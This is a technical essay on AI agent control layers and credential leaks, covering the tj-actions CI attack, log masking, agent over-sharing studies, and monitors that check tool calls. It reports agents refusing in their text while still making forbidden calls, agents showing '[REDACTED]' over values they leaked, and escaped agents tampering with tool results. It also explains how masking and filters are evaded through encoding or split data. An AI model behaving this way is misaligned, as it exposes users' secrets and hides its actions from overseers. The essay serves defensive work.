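In March 2025, attackers made other people's build jobs print secrets. A GitHub workflow can include an action, a ready-made step that somebody else maintains. More than 23,000 repositories used `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files changed in a commit or pull request. The attackers redirected the action's version tags, including old ones, to a malicious commit (GitHub Advisory Database, *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3*, 2025). Workflows that referred to a tag then ran the attackers' code, although their owners had changed nothing. The code took secrets from the memory of the program that ran the job and printed them in the log, where anyone could read them if the repository's logs were public.

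The secrets included access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, tokens for the package registry npm and private RSA keys, according to *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The attackers may have got in through another compromised action, `reviewdog/action-setup`. The advisory dates the exposure to 14 and 15 March, but CISA asked users to check every run since 12 March and immediately replace any secrets they found in the logs. The figure of 23,000 counts repositories that used the action, and many may have lost nothing, for example because their logs were private.

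The jobs had permission to read their secrets, and any step in a job may write to the log, so a permission check on individual calls would have found nothing unusual. The workflow's owner could have prevented the substitution by referring to the action by its full commit hash, which always identifies the same version, instead of a tag, which an attacker can move. GitHub recommends this, although Dependabot, its security alert service, doesn't warn users about vulnerable actions pinned this way.

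### How log masking works

GitHub tries to keep secrets out of logs by masking them:

1. The runner, the program that carries out the job, has a list of the secrets that the job uses.
2. A step can add other values to the list with the `add-mask` command.
3. The runner searches the job's output for the listed values and blanks out the matches.

GitHub also blanks out some kinds of credentials in workflow logs, even if nobody has registered them. GitHub's *Secrets reference* lists these, including database connection strings and GitHub's own tokens. A payment provider's key has no entry of its own, so a company that uses one has to store it as a secret or register it.

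Masking depends on finding the same string in the output. Suppose the job's only secret is the password `tulip&42`.

| What the log would contain | Does masking hide it? |
|---|---|
| `tulip&42` | Yes |
| `tulip%2642`, the form it takes in a web address | Not reliably, unless a step has registered this form |
| A session token that a service issued in exchange for the password | Only if a step has registered it or GitHub recognizes its type |
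| `tulip&42`, when the stored secret is a JSON file that contains the password | Probably not, because the runner looks for the whole file |
| A password that only another job uses | No |

GitHub's *Secrets* accordingly warns that redaction isn't guaranteed. Older documentation for GitHub Enterprise Server describes masking that also looks for common encodings such as Base64, which rewrites data using letters, digits and a few symbols. In the tj-actions case, the attackers' code encoded the secrets in Base64 twice, which produces a different string from encoding them once. Neither CISA nor the advisory explains whether this was how the secrets got past the masking, but software can't list every possible transformation of a value in advance.

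If an unmasked secret reaches a log, GitHub advises deleting the log and replacing the secret. The secret needs replacing because someone may have copied it before the log was deleted.

### AI agents that expose credentials

An AI agent in a CI job can expose a credential without any malicious code. Adam and colleagues describe an agent that sets up a new project by copying a configuration file containing a private API key from another project. The user then asks the agent to publish the repository on GitHub, and it publishes the key along with the rest of the files. The researchers observed this with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. The user had asked for both the copying and the publishing, so a rule that checks each call separately would have allowed both.

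An agent can also request more data than it needs. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.2 the harmless task of checking the log level on a simulated server. The model read that setting, then made a second call that didn't name a setting and so requested the entire configuration. In a CI job, the reply would have put every password in that configuration into the model's context, and into the build log if the harness records tool results.

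The risk is greatest when an agent reads text from strangers, holds credentials and can publish. A CI agent that answers new issues on a public repository may meet all three conditions. The company can run it in a job without secrets and move any step that needs a credential to a separate job that doesn't read the issues. GitHub can also withhold a protected environment's secrets until a reviewer approves the job, but the reviewer then has to judge what the agent will do with them.

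### Over-sharing when nobody attacks

Hu and colleagues measured how much agents over-share in ordinary office work. Their 2,150 cases cover fields such as healthcare, finance and IT support, and each requires several tools. For example, a clinic's agent registers a patient, takes a payment, sends a notification and hands the case to another team. The tools were simulations that recorded the arguments they received, and a program compared these records with a table listing who needs which information. The cases contained no text meant to mislead the agents.

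On the 1,150 cases that the researchers wrote from scratch, the nine agents, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the task. They scored between 19 and 28 on an index of over-sharing, where 0 is perfect. The index averages five leak rates. The simplest is the share of private facts that the agent included in calls that should have left them out, with each fact counted separately for each call. The agents included 51% of these facts in support tickets and 35% in handoff messages.

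Tickets and handoffs have free-text fields such as `summary` or `work_notes`, where a model can easily paste all the information it has about the case. The agents were not given the table, so the scores measure their default behavior, not their ability to follow a privacy policy.

Telling the model to protect private data has mixed results. Li and Xu gave three older models, including GPT-4o, 20 everyday tasks each, and found unnecessary private data in 81 to 88% of the calls. With explicit privacy instructions, the figure was still 36 to 76%. In *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026), four newer models followed a privacy instruction much more closely, releasing at most 8% of the values they should have withheld or asked about. But they also withheld data that the tools needed, and their average success rate on everyday tasks fell from 97% to about 75%.

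### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into a web page, an email or an issue comment, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The resulting call may look like an accidental leak, but the attacker chooses which data to take and where to send it, and can reword the instructions when a defense blocks them. Removing unnecessary fields from a weather query doesn't stop the model from following an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger.

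Newer models resist hidden instructions better. Shim and colleagues note OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol has a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. In their own experiments, a person talks to somebody else's agent and tries to get private information out of it, without using hidden instructions. An agent defended only by a carefully designed prompt leaked 44 to 76% of the private items when the researchers reframed the requests. Earlier attacks on the same defense had obtained 2 to 3%.

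Shim and colleagues attribute this to where the defense was placed. The model was instructed in its prompt to check for consent whenever it received a request for information, but it first had to recognize the request from text the attacker had written. A check on the outgoing call doesn't depend on how the conversation went.

### Refusing in words while making the call

A model's reply is poor evidence of what it did with its tools. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools that returned planted personal data. In most scenarios the user tried a known trick to get forbidden information, and in the rest the user asked for it directly. A program recorded every forbidden call the model attempted and checked whether the model refused in its final reply.

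Even when the instructions told the models to verify that each action was authorized, 219 of about 4,500 runs combined a refusal in the text with a forbidden call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. Some of these cases are less serious than they sound, because the calls come before the final reply and a model may fetch a record, notice the problem and refuse to pass the data on. In other cases, GPT-5.2's text showed "[REDACTED]" while its tool calls contained unredacted values, such as social security numbers (all invented for the test), so somebody who read only the reply would have thought the data was safe.

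The researchers repeated the runs with runtime rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. They counted a leak when a model attempted a forbidden call and the planted data appeared in its reply. Under neutral instructions, leaks fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and by up to 31 points for GLM-4.7, but they didn't disappear. GLM-4.7 leaked in an average of 57% of runs with and without the rules combined, so roughly a third of its runs probably still leaked with the rules on.

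The rules did not detectably change how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the test could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. This isn't surprising, since the models received no information about the rules until one blocked a call. If a company switches such rules off after a month without leaks, the old leaks will probably return.

The rules also classed some legitimate calls as forbidden. This happened in 3.8% of 3,887 harmless control runs, most of them with DeepSeek V3.2.

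### Sending only the declared fields

Field projection limits each call to the fields its destination needs. It works as follows:

1. For each tool, somebody lists the fields it may receive.
2. When the caller proposes a call, the control layer creates a new, empty one.
3. It copies the listed fields into the new call and discards the rest.
4. When the tool replies, the control layer does the same with a list of fields that the caller may receive.

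For `charge_customer`, the first list would contain the customer, the amount and the currency, so an agent's note about the customer's money troubles would not leave the company. The second list might contain only the charge number and the status, which keeps card details out of the model's context. The control layer should discard an unlisted field if it only carries information, but refuse the call if the field would change what the tool does, as a request for a dry run would.

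Projection uses a list to permit or forbid whole fields, so it can't check the text inside them. If the list permits a loosely defined text field such as `query` or `notes`, any text in that field gets through. Fu and Fu cite a count of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's custom GPTs, in which 36.9% had at least one such field.

Li and Xu's system, ToolMinimize, rewrites the values as well. It can delete a value, replace it with a made-up one, shorten it or make it more general. To measure the exposure, it gives each piece of private data in a call the cost

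sensitivity × exposure × necessity

and adds up the results. Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure is 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device and 1 for an outside company without a data agreement. The last factor is 0 if the tool needs the data and 1 if it doesn't. In the weather query, the hospital's name costs 4, and the street and the postal code cost 3 each, for a total of 10. After ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY", the total is 0.

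On 307 calls by the three older models, the rewriter reduced this leakage by 81 to 92%, and all the rewritten arguments remained usable. But it finds private data mainly with fixed patterns, and in its basic version these caught only about 43% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. Rewriting can also make a correct argument wrong, for example by reducing a location to the city, which is enough for a weather forecast but not for directions to the hospital.

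ArguShield, Fu and Fu's system, splits a call into individual values and checks where each one came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the recipient may have it. It sends the values that pass all three checks. If a value might be useful but the user hasn't approved it, such as a phone number from a stored profile, ArguShield asks the user and holds the value until they agree. It removes all other values.

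In tests on 120 invented tasks, unprotected agents released 84% of the values they should have withheld or asked about in everyday tasks, and 76% in high-risk ones. With ArguShield, they released 9% and 6%. Task success stayed at 97%, assuming the user approved every request. It was still 93% if the user rejected them all, which suggests that many of the questions weren't necessary. The system asked the user about a fifth of all values, and a person booking a trip who has to answer several questions per call may stop reading them.

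### Keeping secrets out of reach and limiting connections

A caller can't leak a secret it never receives, so an agent's harness, not the agent, should attach the payment key. For scripts and CI bots, the secret must also stay out of the machine's memory, as the tj-actions case showed. The charge could move from the release job to a separate job that contains no third-party actions. GitHub's own machines start each job in a clean, isolated environment, but a company's own machine may run two jobs side by side, and one can sometimes read secrets the other passes on the command line.

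Short-lived tokens, which GitHub recommends for cloud services, limit the damage if a secret still ends up in a log.

Redaction removes sensitive text from data that has to be sent, for instance from a tool result before the model reads it. Like log masking, it detects known strings and patterns more reliably than meaning. It could remove the name of the bank in Lyon from an announcement but leave a description that identifies the bank.

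A limit on outgoing connections restricts which servers a job may contact. The security company StepSecurity discovered the tj-actions attack because its software flagged an unexpected connection, which the malicious code had opened to download more of its own code. A strict list of permitted servers would probably have blocked the download, but it would not have stopped the leak, because the secrets left through the build log, which every job uses. Such a list also doesn't help when an agent publishes a key in a public repository, because the agent has to be able to reach GitHub. The chat program needs a separate list of the servers from which it may load images in replies.

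### Data-flow tracking

Data-flow tracking labels data when a caller reads it and checks the labels before the caller sends anything. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use labels with two parts, a set of permitted readers *R* and a trust level *t*. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂)).

Only people who may read both pieces may read the result, and it is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy piece. The model's context combines everything the agent has read, so its label changes as the release agent works:

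| The agent reads | Label of that data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The features of version 3.2 | Everyone, trusted | Everyone, trusted |
| The record of C-1047 | Finance and the payment provider, trusted | Finance and the payment provider, trusted |
| A stranger's comment on the release | Everyone, suspicious | Finance and the payment provider, suspicious |

The agent may post a public announcement only if the label includes everyone as a reader, so it may post after the first row but not after the second. The charge requires a trusted label that includes the payment provider. The control layer therefore allows the charge after the second row but refuses it after the third, because the stranger's comment might have influenced the amount. The label's list of readers guards against accidental over-sharing, and its trust level guards against hidden instructions.

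The label depends on what the agent has read, not on what it writes, so paraphrasing or encoding the customer's name does not change the label. For the same reason, the control layer also blocks an announcement that mentions no customer. Because the label can only become stricter, an agent that has read something private or suspicious may be unable to finish its job. For example, the release agent has good reason to make the charge before the announcement, but once it has read the customer's record, it can no longer post anything in public.

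Kravchenko and colleagues offer several solutions. A person or a rule the company has registered can approve one exact call without changing the label. A trusted program can remove private information from a text and give the rest a new label. The agent can also start a temporary copy of itself to read the comment. The copy returns only a value from a fixed list, such as `bug`, `question` or `other`, and the main agent never sees the comment. The copy may still return the wrong value if the comment misleads it, so the company has to decide how much to trust the answer.

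The check also has to happen before the data is sent. One tool in their tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A control layer that checks only the existing label detects no private data and allows the call, so their control layer calculates the label that the call would produce.

Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. If the runs were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 0.2%, and that estimate applies only to attacks like the ones they tried. They evaluated the system with policies for these particular benchmarks, and the corresponding author works for a vendor, Archestra.

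Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, labels private records by their owner and checks every call that writes or shares something. When the labels aren't enough to decide, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the protected records. This second model doesn't receive the conversation, so the other party can't use it to manipulate the check. Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the private items. It completed 72.4% of the harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defenses. In one of the attacks, run with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was 34.7% under an existing defense and zero under FlowSeal. The results were stable across three different agent models, as one would expect of a check that runs outside the agent model.

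Other systems attach labels more finely. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), CaMeL separates an agent's plan of action from the data that passes through it, which limits how outside text can influence the agent's actions. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs a call used and keeps only their labels. In a test with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. With such a system, the release agent could post more of its harmless announcements after reading the customer's record, but it would occasionally post one that the full labels would have stopped.

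## The control layer: what it must see and enforce

Retry budgets, outboxes and lists of permitted fields can all be parts of one control layer, and a call reaches the tool only if the layer lets it through. For every call, the layer computes a decision

*d* = *f*(*c*, *i*, *R*, *h*),

where *c* is the call (the tool's name and arguments), *i* the caller's identity, *R* the rules and *h* the history of earlier calls and replies. The decision can be to allow the call, change it, delay it, refuse it or ask a person. The layer is model-agnostic if *f* uses no property of the model that proposed the call. A shell script and an AI agent that request the same charge from the same account, after the same history, then get the same decision.

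A prompt instruction such as "never charge a customer without approval" or a trained tendency to refuse certain requests affects which calls a model proposes. Neither is a control layer, because it can't stop a forbidden call that the model proposes anyway. A second model that judges calls is closer to a control layer because it is separate from the caller, but its verdict is a prediction and blocks nothing until ordinary code acts on it.

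*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same policy as an instruction and as a guard that checks each call before it runs. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, a set of 100 attacks and 50 harmless tasks. Without a defense, 22% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 17% with the instruction and 4% with the guard. However, the agent completed only 75% of the harmless tasks with the guard, compared with 86% with either the instruction or no defense.

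A reviewing model can also detect a problem without preventing it. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) attacked a system in which a model reviewed outgoing text for a forbidden value. In some runs the value got out even though the system had detected it. When code deleted the value instead, no verbatim copy got out.

### Five premises

The idea of such a checkpoint is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. Nobody should be able to bypass or tamper with the monitor, and it should be small enough to verify.

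The argument that a control layer prevents a particular failure has five premises:

1. Every call that could cause the failure passes through the layer.
2. The failure shows in the call, the caller's identity or the history.
3. The rule gives the right verdict on the call.
4. The layer decides before the effect happens.
5. The tool behaves as its contract declares.

If all five are true, the harmful effect doesn't happen. If any is false, the effect can happen even though the layer's own code has no bugs.

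### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder call the first premise complete mediation in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It means that the system checks every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. For the release job, that covers the script somebody runs by hand after a crash. Saltzer and Schroeder are also skeptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the caller's authority may have changed since then. A control layer that has stored the release agent's permission to charge C-1047 may still allow the charge after the customer has cancelled.

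A control layer may miss some calls because a modern computer offers so many routes to the outside. An agent with a shell and a network connection can write its own program to contact the payment provider, or find a forgotten token, as happened at PocketOS. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) acknowledge in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* that a caller with its own credentials for a service can bypass their system. Qin and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their guard can't enforce anything if a framework runs generated code outside it or a tool server hides its side effects.

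But a company doesn't have to watch every route if requests sent through the unwatched ones fail. If only the control layer holds the payment key, a program the agent writes can still contact the provider, but the provider will reject its request. The difficult part is then managing keys. That is a familiar problem, but a single token left in a file the agent can read is enough to let it bypass the control layer.

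The caller must also be unable to change the layer or its records, because a rule that depends on the history is unreliable if the agent can edit that history. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into an attack by escaped OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

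### What a shell command hides

Suppose the release job has to delete the files of an old build. The information available to the control layer depends on the tool.

| Call | What the layer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| `delete_folder(path="/builds/3.1")` | The action and the named folder |
| `run_command("rm -rf /builds/3.1")` | The same, if the layer can parse shell commands |
| `run_command("rm -rf $OLD")` | A deletion, but not its target unless the layer knows the variable |
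| `run_command("./cleanup.sh")` | The name of a script |

To judge the last command, the layer would have to read the script and everything the script runs.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) presents a control layer for agents on a developer's own machine and tests it on 14 calls. The layer made the intended decision on 13. It should have asked the user about the other, `rm -rf /tmp/test`, but refused it outright because the rule forbidding `rm -rf /` checks only whether a command begins with that text. This mistake was on the safe side, but a rule that compares text in this way would also miss `rm -r -f /`, which deletes the same files as `rm -rf /`.

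Structured tools and sandboxes reduce the problem, but neither helps when each call is harmless and only the combination does damage. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two agents contribute `12` and `34` to a shared task, and a third joins them into the access code `1234` and sends it to somebody who shouldn't have it. A filter that looks for the complete code finds nothing in either contribution.

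In a test of 480 forbidden actions of this kind, 413 went through when the layer examined each contribution separately, and none did when it examined all the contributions together. Examining them together didn't block more authorized actions, as the layer let through 459 of 480 either way.

Giving the control layer more history doesn't always solve the problem. In a test with up to 16 agents, Zhang and colleagues split a record across as many agents as possible. In 19 of 168 cases, the layer had every piece but couldn't establish that the pieces belonged to the same record. It then let the action proceed, because its rule applied only to records it had identified. Refusing all unidentified cases would have stopped these actions but also blocked legitimate work.

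Some failures leave no trace in the history at all, such as a charge to the wrong one of two firms with similar names.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even with complete information about every step so far, a monitor can't enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that mechanisms which observe a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property forbids some bad event, so every violation becomes definite at a particular step, and nothing the program does later can repair it. Basin (2012) summarizes the result as two conditions: the sequence of actions is enough to judge a run, and nothing bad happens at any point in an acceptable run.

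Suppose the release agent has three possible actions. It can read the customer's record, charge the customer or post the announcement. The company's rule is that the agent may not post anything after it has read the record. The monitor needs to remember only one fact:

| State | Read the record | Charge | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record not read yet | Allow, and change to "record read" | Allow | Allow |
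| Record read | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

If the agent posts, reads and charges, the monitor allows all three actions. If it reads, charges and posts, the monitor blocks the third. The monitor's decision doesn't depend on why the agent is posting or what will happen next. Schneider gives a rule with the same structure, which forbids a program to send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, some of which may be hard to find.

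A monitor that can only refuse calls can't enforce the rule "every charge must be followed by a receipt". If the agent has charged the customer and sent no receipt, the receipt may still be its next action, so the monitor never has a specific call to refuse. It can enforce a related rule, such as "no second charge until the receipt for the first one has gone out". A more powerful layer, which can hold calls back or add its own, could also delay the charge until the receipt is ready.

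A monitor can't enforce a deadline by stopping the agent. "The receipt must go out within ten minutes" is a safety property, since a violation is definite once ten minutes have passed without a receipt. But if the monitor stops the agent after nine minutes, time still runs out with the receipt unsent.

Checking a rule about information can require comparing several possible runs. Suppose the release job posts the announcement at 9:00 if C-1047 has paid and at 10:00 if it hasn't. Anyone who knows this can tell from the time of the post whether the customer has paid. A monitor that observes a post at 9:00 can't distinguish this job from one that always posts at 9:00 and reveals nothing. To do so, the monitor would have to know what the job would have done if the customer hadn't paid. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule that does fit Schneider's conditions. For example, a monitor can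 use data-flow labels to block all public posts after the job reads a private record, including harmless ones.

Most of the controls in the earlier sections enforce safety properties, such as no charge above 2,000 euros, no more than 20 calls per task, and no second charge with the same invoice number. A monitor can't enforce "charge the customer whom the manager meant" because the manager's intention isn't one of the steps it observes.

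### Rules that block too much

Schneider points out that enforcing a strict rule also enforces every looser one, and that the strictest rule permits nothing. A control layer that refuses every call therefore enforces every safety property, so the number of attacks a layer has blocked is a poor measure of its quality.

Zhang and colleagues respond to this by pairing each forbidden action with a legitimate one that the same scenario requires. They score each pair as

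*C* = (1 − *D*) × *A*,

where *D* is 1 if the forbidden action went ahead, and *A* is 1 if the agent completed the legitimate one. The score is 1 only if the layer got both right. A layer that refuses everything scores 0.

In one of their tests, the two actions used values of the same type, such as two access codes, and the policy allowed the agent to use only one of them. A filter that checked only the type of data withheld most of the forbidden values but never got both halves of a pair right. When the layer also had data on which record each value belonged to, and code deleted the forbidden value, about 99% of the pairs were right. In 2,304 runs of the final version, no forbidden value leaked verbatim, though the test didn't count paraphrases.

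They also tested an enforced gate on 24 scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a public test of tool-using agents under attack. One agent passed a legitimate task and a harmful instruction to a second agent, which ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and was told to attempt both. The harmful call went through in 21 scenarios without the gate and in none with it. Even with the gate, four scenarios ended in a state that counts as a violation in AgentDojo.

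The number of successful tasks rose from 9 to 21 with the gate, because AgentDojo counts a task as failed if the agent causes unwanted changes along the way. In one scenario, the agent created the requested lunch appointment in both conditions, but without the gate it also forwarded a private email. The gate didn't make the agent better at the work itself, since the agent made exactly the prescribed legitimate call in 5 of the 24 scenarios both with and without it. In an exploratory test with a Qwen model, the gate lowered the number of successful tasks.

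### Fixed, stateful and task-specific rules

A critic can accept all this and still doubt that anyone can write the right rules for an agent with open-ended tasks. Hua and colleagues distinguish objective rules, such as "never send money to account 183509", from subjective ones, such as "never send money to people I don't like". Ordinary code can check only objective rules, and many of the rules people want an agent to follow are subjective.

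Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what a caller may do and refusing everything else, which they call a fail-safe default. If somebody forgets to list a legitimate action, the system refuses the call and people soon notice the mistake. If the rules instead list what is forbidden, a forgotten entry lets a harmful call through, perhaps unnoticed. The safer default interrupts work, and how much depends on how closely the list fits the task.

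A fixed rule applies the same way to every task. AgentWall, for instance, always refuses access to a developer's private login keys and always asks before deleting database rows. Such rules are easy to read and test, but they can't distinguish a charge that is part of the task from one that isn't.

A stateful rule also uses the history, as the monitor with two states does. Caps on total spending are of this kind.

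AIRGuard, Qin and colleagues' system, sets task-specific rules by attaching a record of authority to each task. The record specifies who granted the authority, which actions and targets it covers, and when it expires. A single step can have less authority than the whole task but never more. Only the user, a trusted policy or explicit consent can grant authority. If a web page describes an outside address as an "audit" service, the agent may use that information in its reasoning, but the page can't authorize the agent to send a report there.

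AIRGuard also estimates how dangerous each sensitive call is. The estimate can make the decision stricter but can't permit a call outside the agent's authority. This is a sensible way to use fallible judgments in a control layer, because an estimate that is too low can't expand that authority.

Qin and colleagues tested the system on DTAP-150 and on AgentTrap, which contains 91 attacks hidden in add-on skills and helper files, along with 50 harmless tasks. These are four of the eight combinations:

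| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3%, 5.5% | 88%, 84% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7%, 9.9% | 94%, 94% |
| DTAP-150, Haiku 4.5 | 18%, 6% | 94%, 76% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27%, 3% | 90%, 78% |

The drop in harmless tasks completed was small on AgentTrap and considerable on DTAP-150, where the tasks involve business systems in fields such as finance, law and telecoms. Two existing defenses, ARGUS and MELON, caused an even larger drop on DTAP-150. With Haiku 4.5, the agent completed 52% of the harmless tasks under ARGUS and 42% under MELON.

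A permission list can stop an attack that nobody has recognized, as one AgentTrap case shows. A helper script for editing presentations secretly inserted an extra note. ARGUS and MELON classified running the script as part of the task and allowed it. AIRGuard blocked it because the agent had permission to read, write and respond but not to run programs. This kept the note out but also left the user without the edited presentation.

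AIRGuard still let through 17 attacks on the two GPT models in AgentTrap. In 11 of them, it did not identify the decisive step as dangerous. The step looked like part of the task, and a stricter list would probably have blocked legitimate steps of the same kind.

### Deciding before the effect

The layer can easily satisfy the fourth premise for a single call by holding the call until it has decided. Rules in ordinary code are fast enough for this. AgentWall took 0.2 milliseconds on average and never more than 0.75.

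Harm that takes several steps is harder for the control layer to prevent, because the layer may recognize the pattern only after some of them have happened. AIRGuard keeps a record of earlier steps and looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server. When it detects the second step, the agent has read the secret but hasn't sent it anywhere, so refusing the connection still prevents the leak. This works when the last step is the harmful one, but a sequence rule would act too late if the first step deleted a table.

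The situation can also change between the check and the effect, as it did with the slow DNS Enactor at AWS. The control layer can narrow this gap by checking closer to the change, but only the service can close it, by performing the check and the change as one operation.

The control layer can check a tool's reply only after the call has taken effect. If a supplier charges a customer and sends back a malformed confirmation, the control layer can reject the confirmation, but this does not reverse the charge.

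### A test without a model

The fifth premise fails whenever a service loses a reply, ignores an idempotency key or does something its documentation doesn't mention. Waghmare and Sufi tested how a control layer handles such services, using scripts instead of language models to propose the calls.

The Open Process Control Plane (OPCP) connects a company's programs to interchangeable outside suppliers, such as two payment providers. It removes undeclared fields from a call, checks the caller's authority, rules out unsuitable suppliers, picks one of the rest and records the outcome. If a supplier definitely refuses, OPCP tries the next one. If the outcome is unknown, it stops and records which supplier to ask. A retry with the same key goes back to that supplier.

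The main experiment ran 50 variants of each of 12 scenarios under four policies, for a total of 2,400 episodes. One policy was OPCP, and another, the "conservative composition", was a separately written program with the same logic. After every error, the "retry-all" policy went to the next supplier and the "stop-all" policy gave up. The suppliers were small programs on the same computer, and a separate ledger recorded every effect.

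When a supplier definitely refused, OPCP completed all 50 calls through another supplier, and stop-all completed none. In three scenarios, the call took effect but the reply was missing, malformed or lacked the required evidence. Retry-all reported success in all 150 of these episodes but caused a duplicate each time. OPCP reported the outcome as unknown and caused no duplicates.

OPCP also stopped when retrying would have been safe. When a timeout occurred before any effect, retry-all safely completed all 50 calls, while OPCP completed none because it could not distinguish this timeout from a lost reply.

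OPCP couldn't prevent duplicates when a supplier ignored keys. In all 50 episodes where it resent a call to such a supplier after a lost reply, the effect happened twice. The other 550 OPCP episodes had no duplicates.

In a second experiment, Waghmare and Sufi killed the OPCP process at one of three moments and restarted it with the order of the two suppliers reversed. All 60 of these episodes ended with a report of success, but 25 contained a duplicate effect:

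| When the process died | OPCP's record only in memory | Record on disk, supplier ignores keys | Record on disk, supplier honors keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effect | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| After the effect, before the reply | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| After OPCP had the reply, before the caller did | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

When OPCP stored its record only in memory, it lost the record of the first supplier and sent the call to the second. The second supplier had never received the key, so the key could not prevent a duplicate even if both suppliers honored keys. When OPCP stored the record on disk, it returned to the first supplier, and the key prevented the duplicate if that supplier honored it. The control layer therefore needs both its own lasting record and a supplier that honors keys.

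A call took a median of about 0.15 milliseconds with one supplier. With 128 suppliers, it took 0.26 milliseconds if OPCP followed a fixed order and 1.41 if it scored them all and picked the best. Scoring is slow because the program recalculates the group's highest cost and delay for every candidate. Input length had a larger effect. A transaction with 256 lines took 5.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 for one with two lines.

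OPCP also keeps records meant to show that a company can safely replace one supplier with another. Its checker accepted a record with no test cases because no test had failed.

These results show how the mechanism behaves under chosen faults, but not how often such faults occur or whether an agent would respond sensibly to "outcome unknown". All the runs used one workstation, and the 50 variants of each scenario repeat the same fault. The conservative composition matched OPCP in every fault episode, so a company could build the same protection from standard parts. Waghmare and Sufi also note that OPCP treats a request with a new key as a new action, and that it would carry out a mistaken ledger entry if the entry was authorized.

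### Five places for the layer

A company can put rules in the harness, a gateway, the tool itself, a library or an operating-system sandbox, but each place has its own gaps.

| Placement | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in a library | Full arguments and the program's own data | Calls that don't use the library |
| Hook in the harness | All the agent's tool calls, its task and the user's approvals | Effects inside a tool or script |
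| Protocol proxy | Calls from many programs over one protocol | Other connections, and often the task |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | Whether a permitted action fits the task |
| The service itself | Every request it receives, and the current state of its data | The caller's task, and calls to other services |

A hook in the harness is convenient because harnesses usually send all tool calls through one shared function. Hua and colleagues use such a hook to record each call's name, arguments and result without changing the tools. AgentWall is a proxy for the Model Context Protocol, so one installation can serve several agent programs. A sandbox covers commands that neither the hook nor the proxy can interpret, but Aravind points out that a command can be wrong even if it runs inside a container.

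For the release job, the harness could check the charge against the task, a sandbox could block other routes to the payment provider, and the provider could reject duplicates. Schneider's theory supports such combinations, because monitors that can only stop a program together enforce all of their rules. But each added monitor may also refuse valid calls.

### Wrappers that solve one problem each

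The guarantee for combined monitors doesn't cover wrappers that repeat calls or change replies. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a workbench for testing such wrappers. The workbench runs an agent normally and saves the tools' replies, then repeats the run with one faulty reply. The developer can then add a wrapper and repeat the run with the same fault. The test suite has ten scenarios for each of 12 kinds of fault.

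They tried several wrappers on their weakest agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how many of ten scenarios it handled correctly.

| Fault | No wrapper | Retry | Schema-aware handling | All wrappers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Outdated data | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Empty result without an error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Hidden instruction to send data out | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

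Retrying fixed the timeouts and server errors but didn't help with outdated data. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the figure from the 2011 census. The response was correctly formatted and included the year, so there was no error to trigger a retry. Three of the five agents in the study reported the old figure as current. A control layer could catch this with a rule about the data's age, but none of the wrappers had one. The wrappers also didn't address hidden instructions to send data out, which explains the unchanged score.

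Retrying also raised the score for denied permissions from 3 to 10, but this is misleading because a real denial is permanent. The workbench changed only one reply, so the second attempt presumably got the normal answer.

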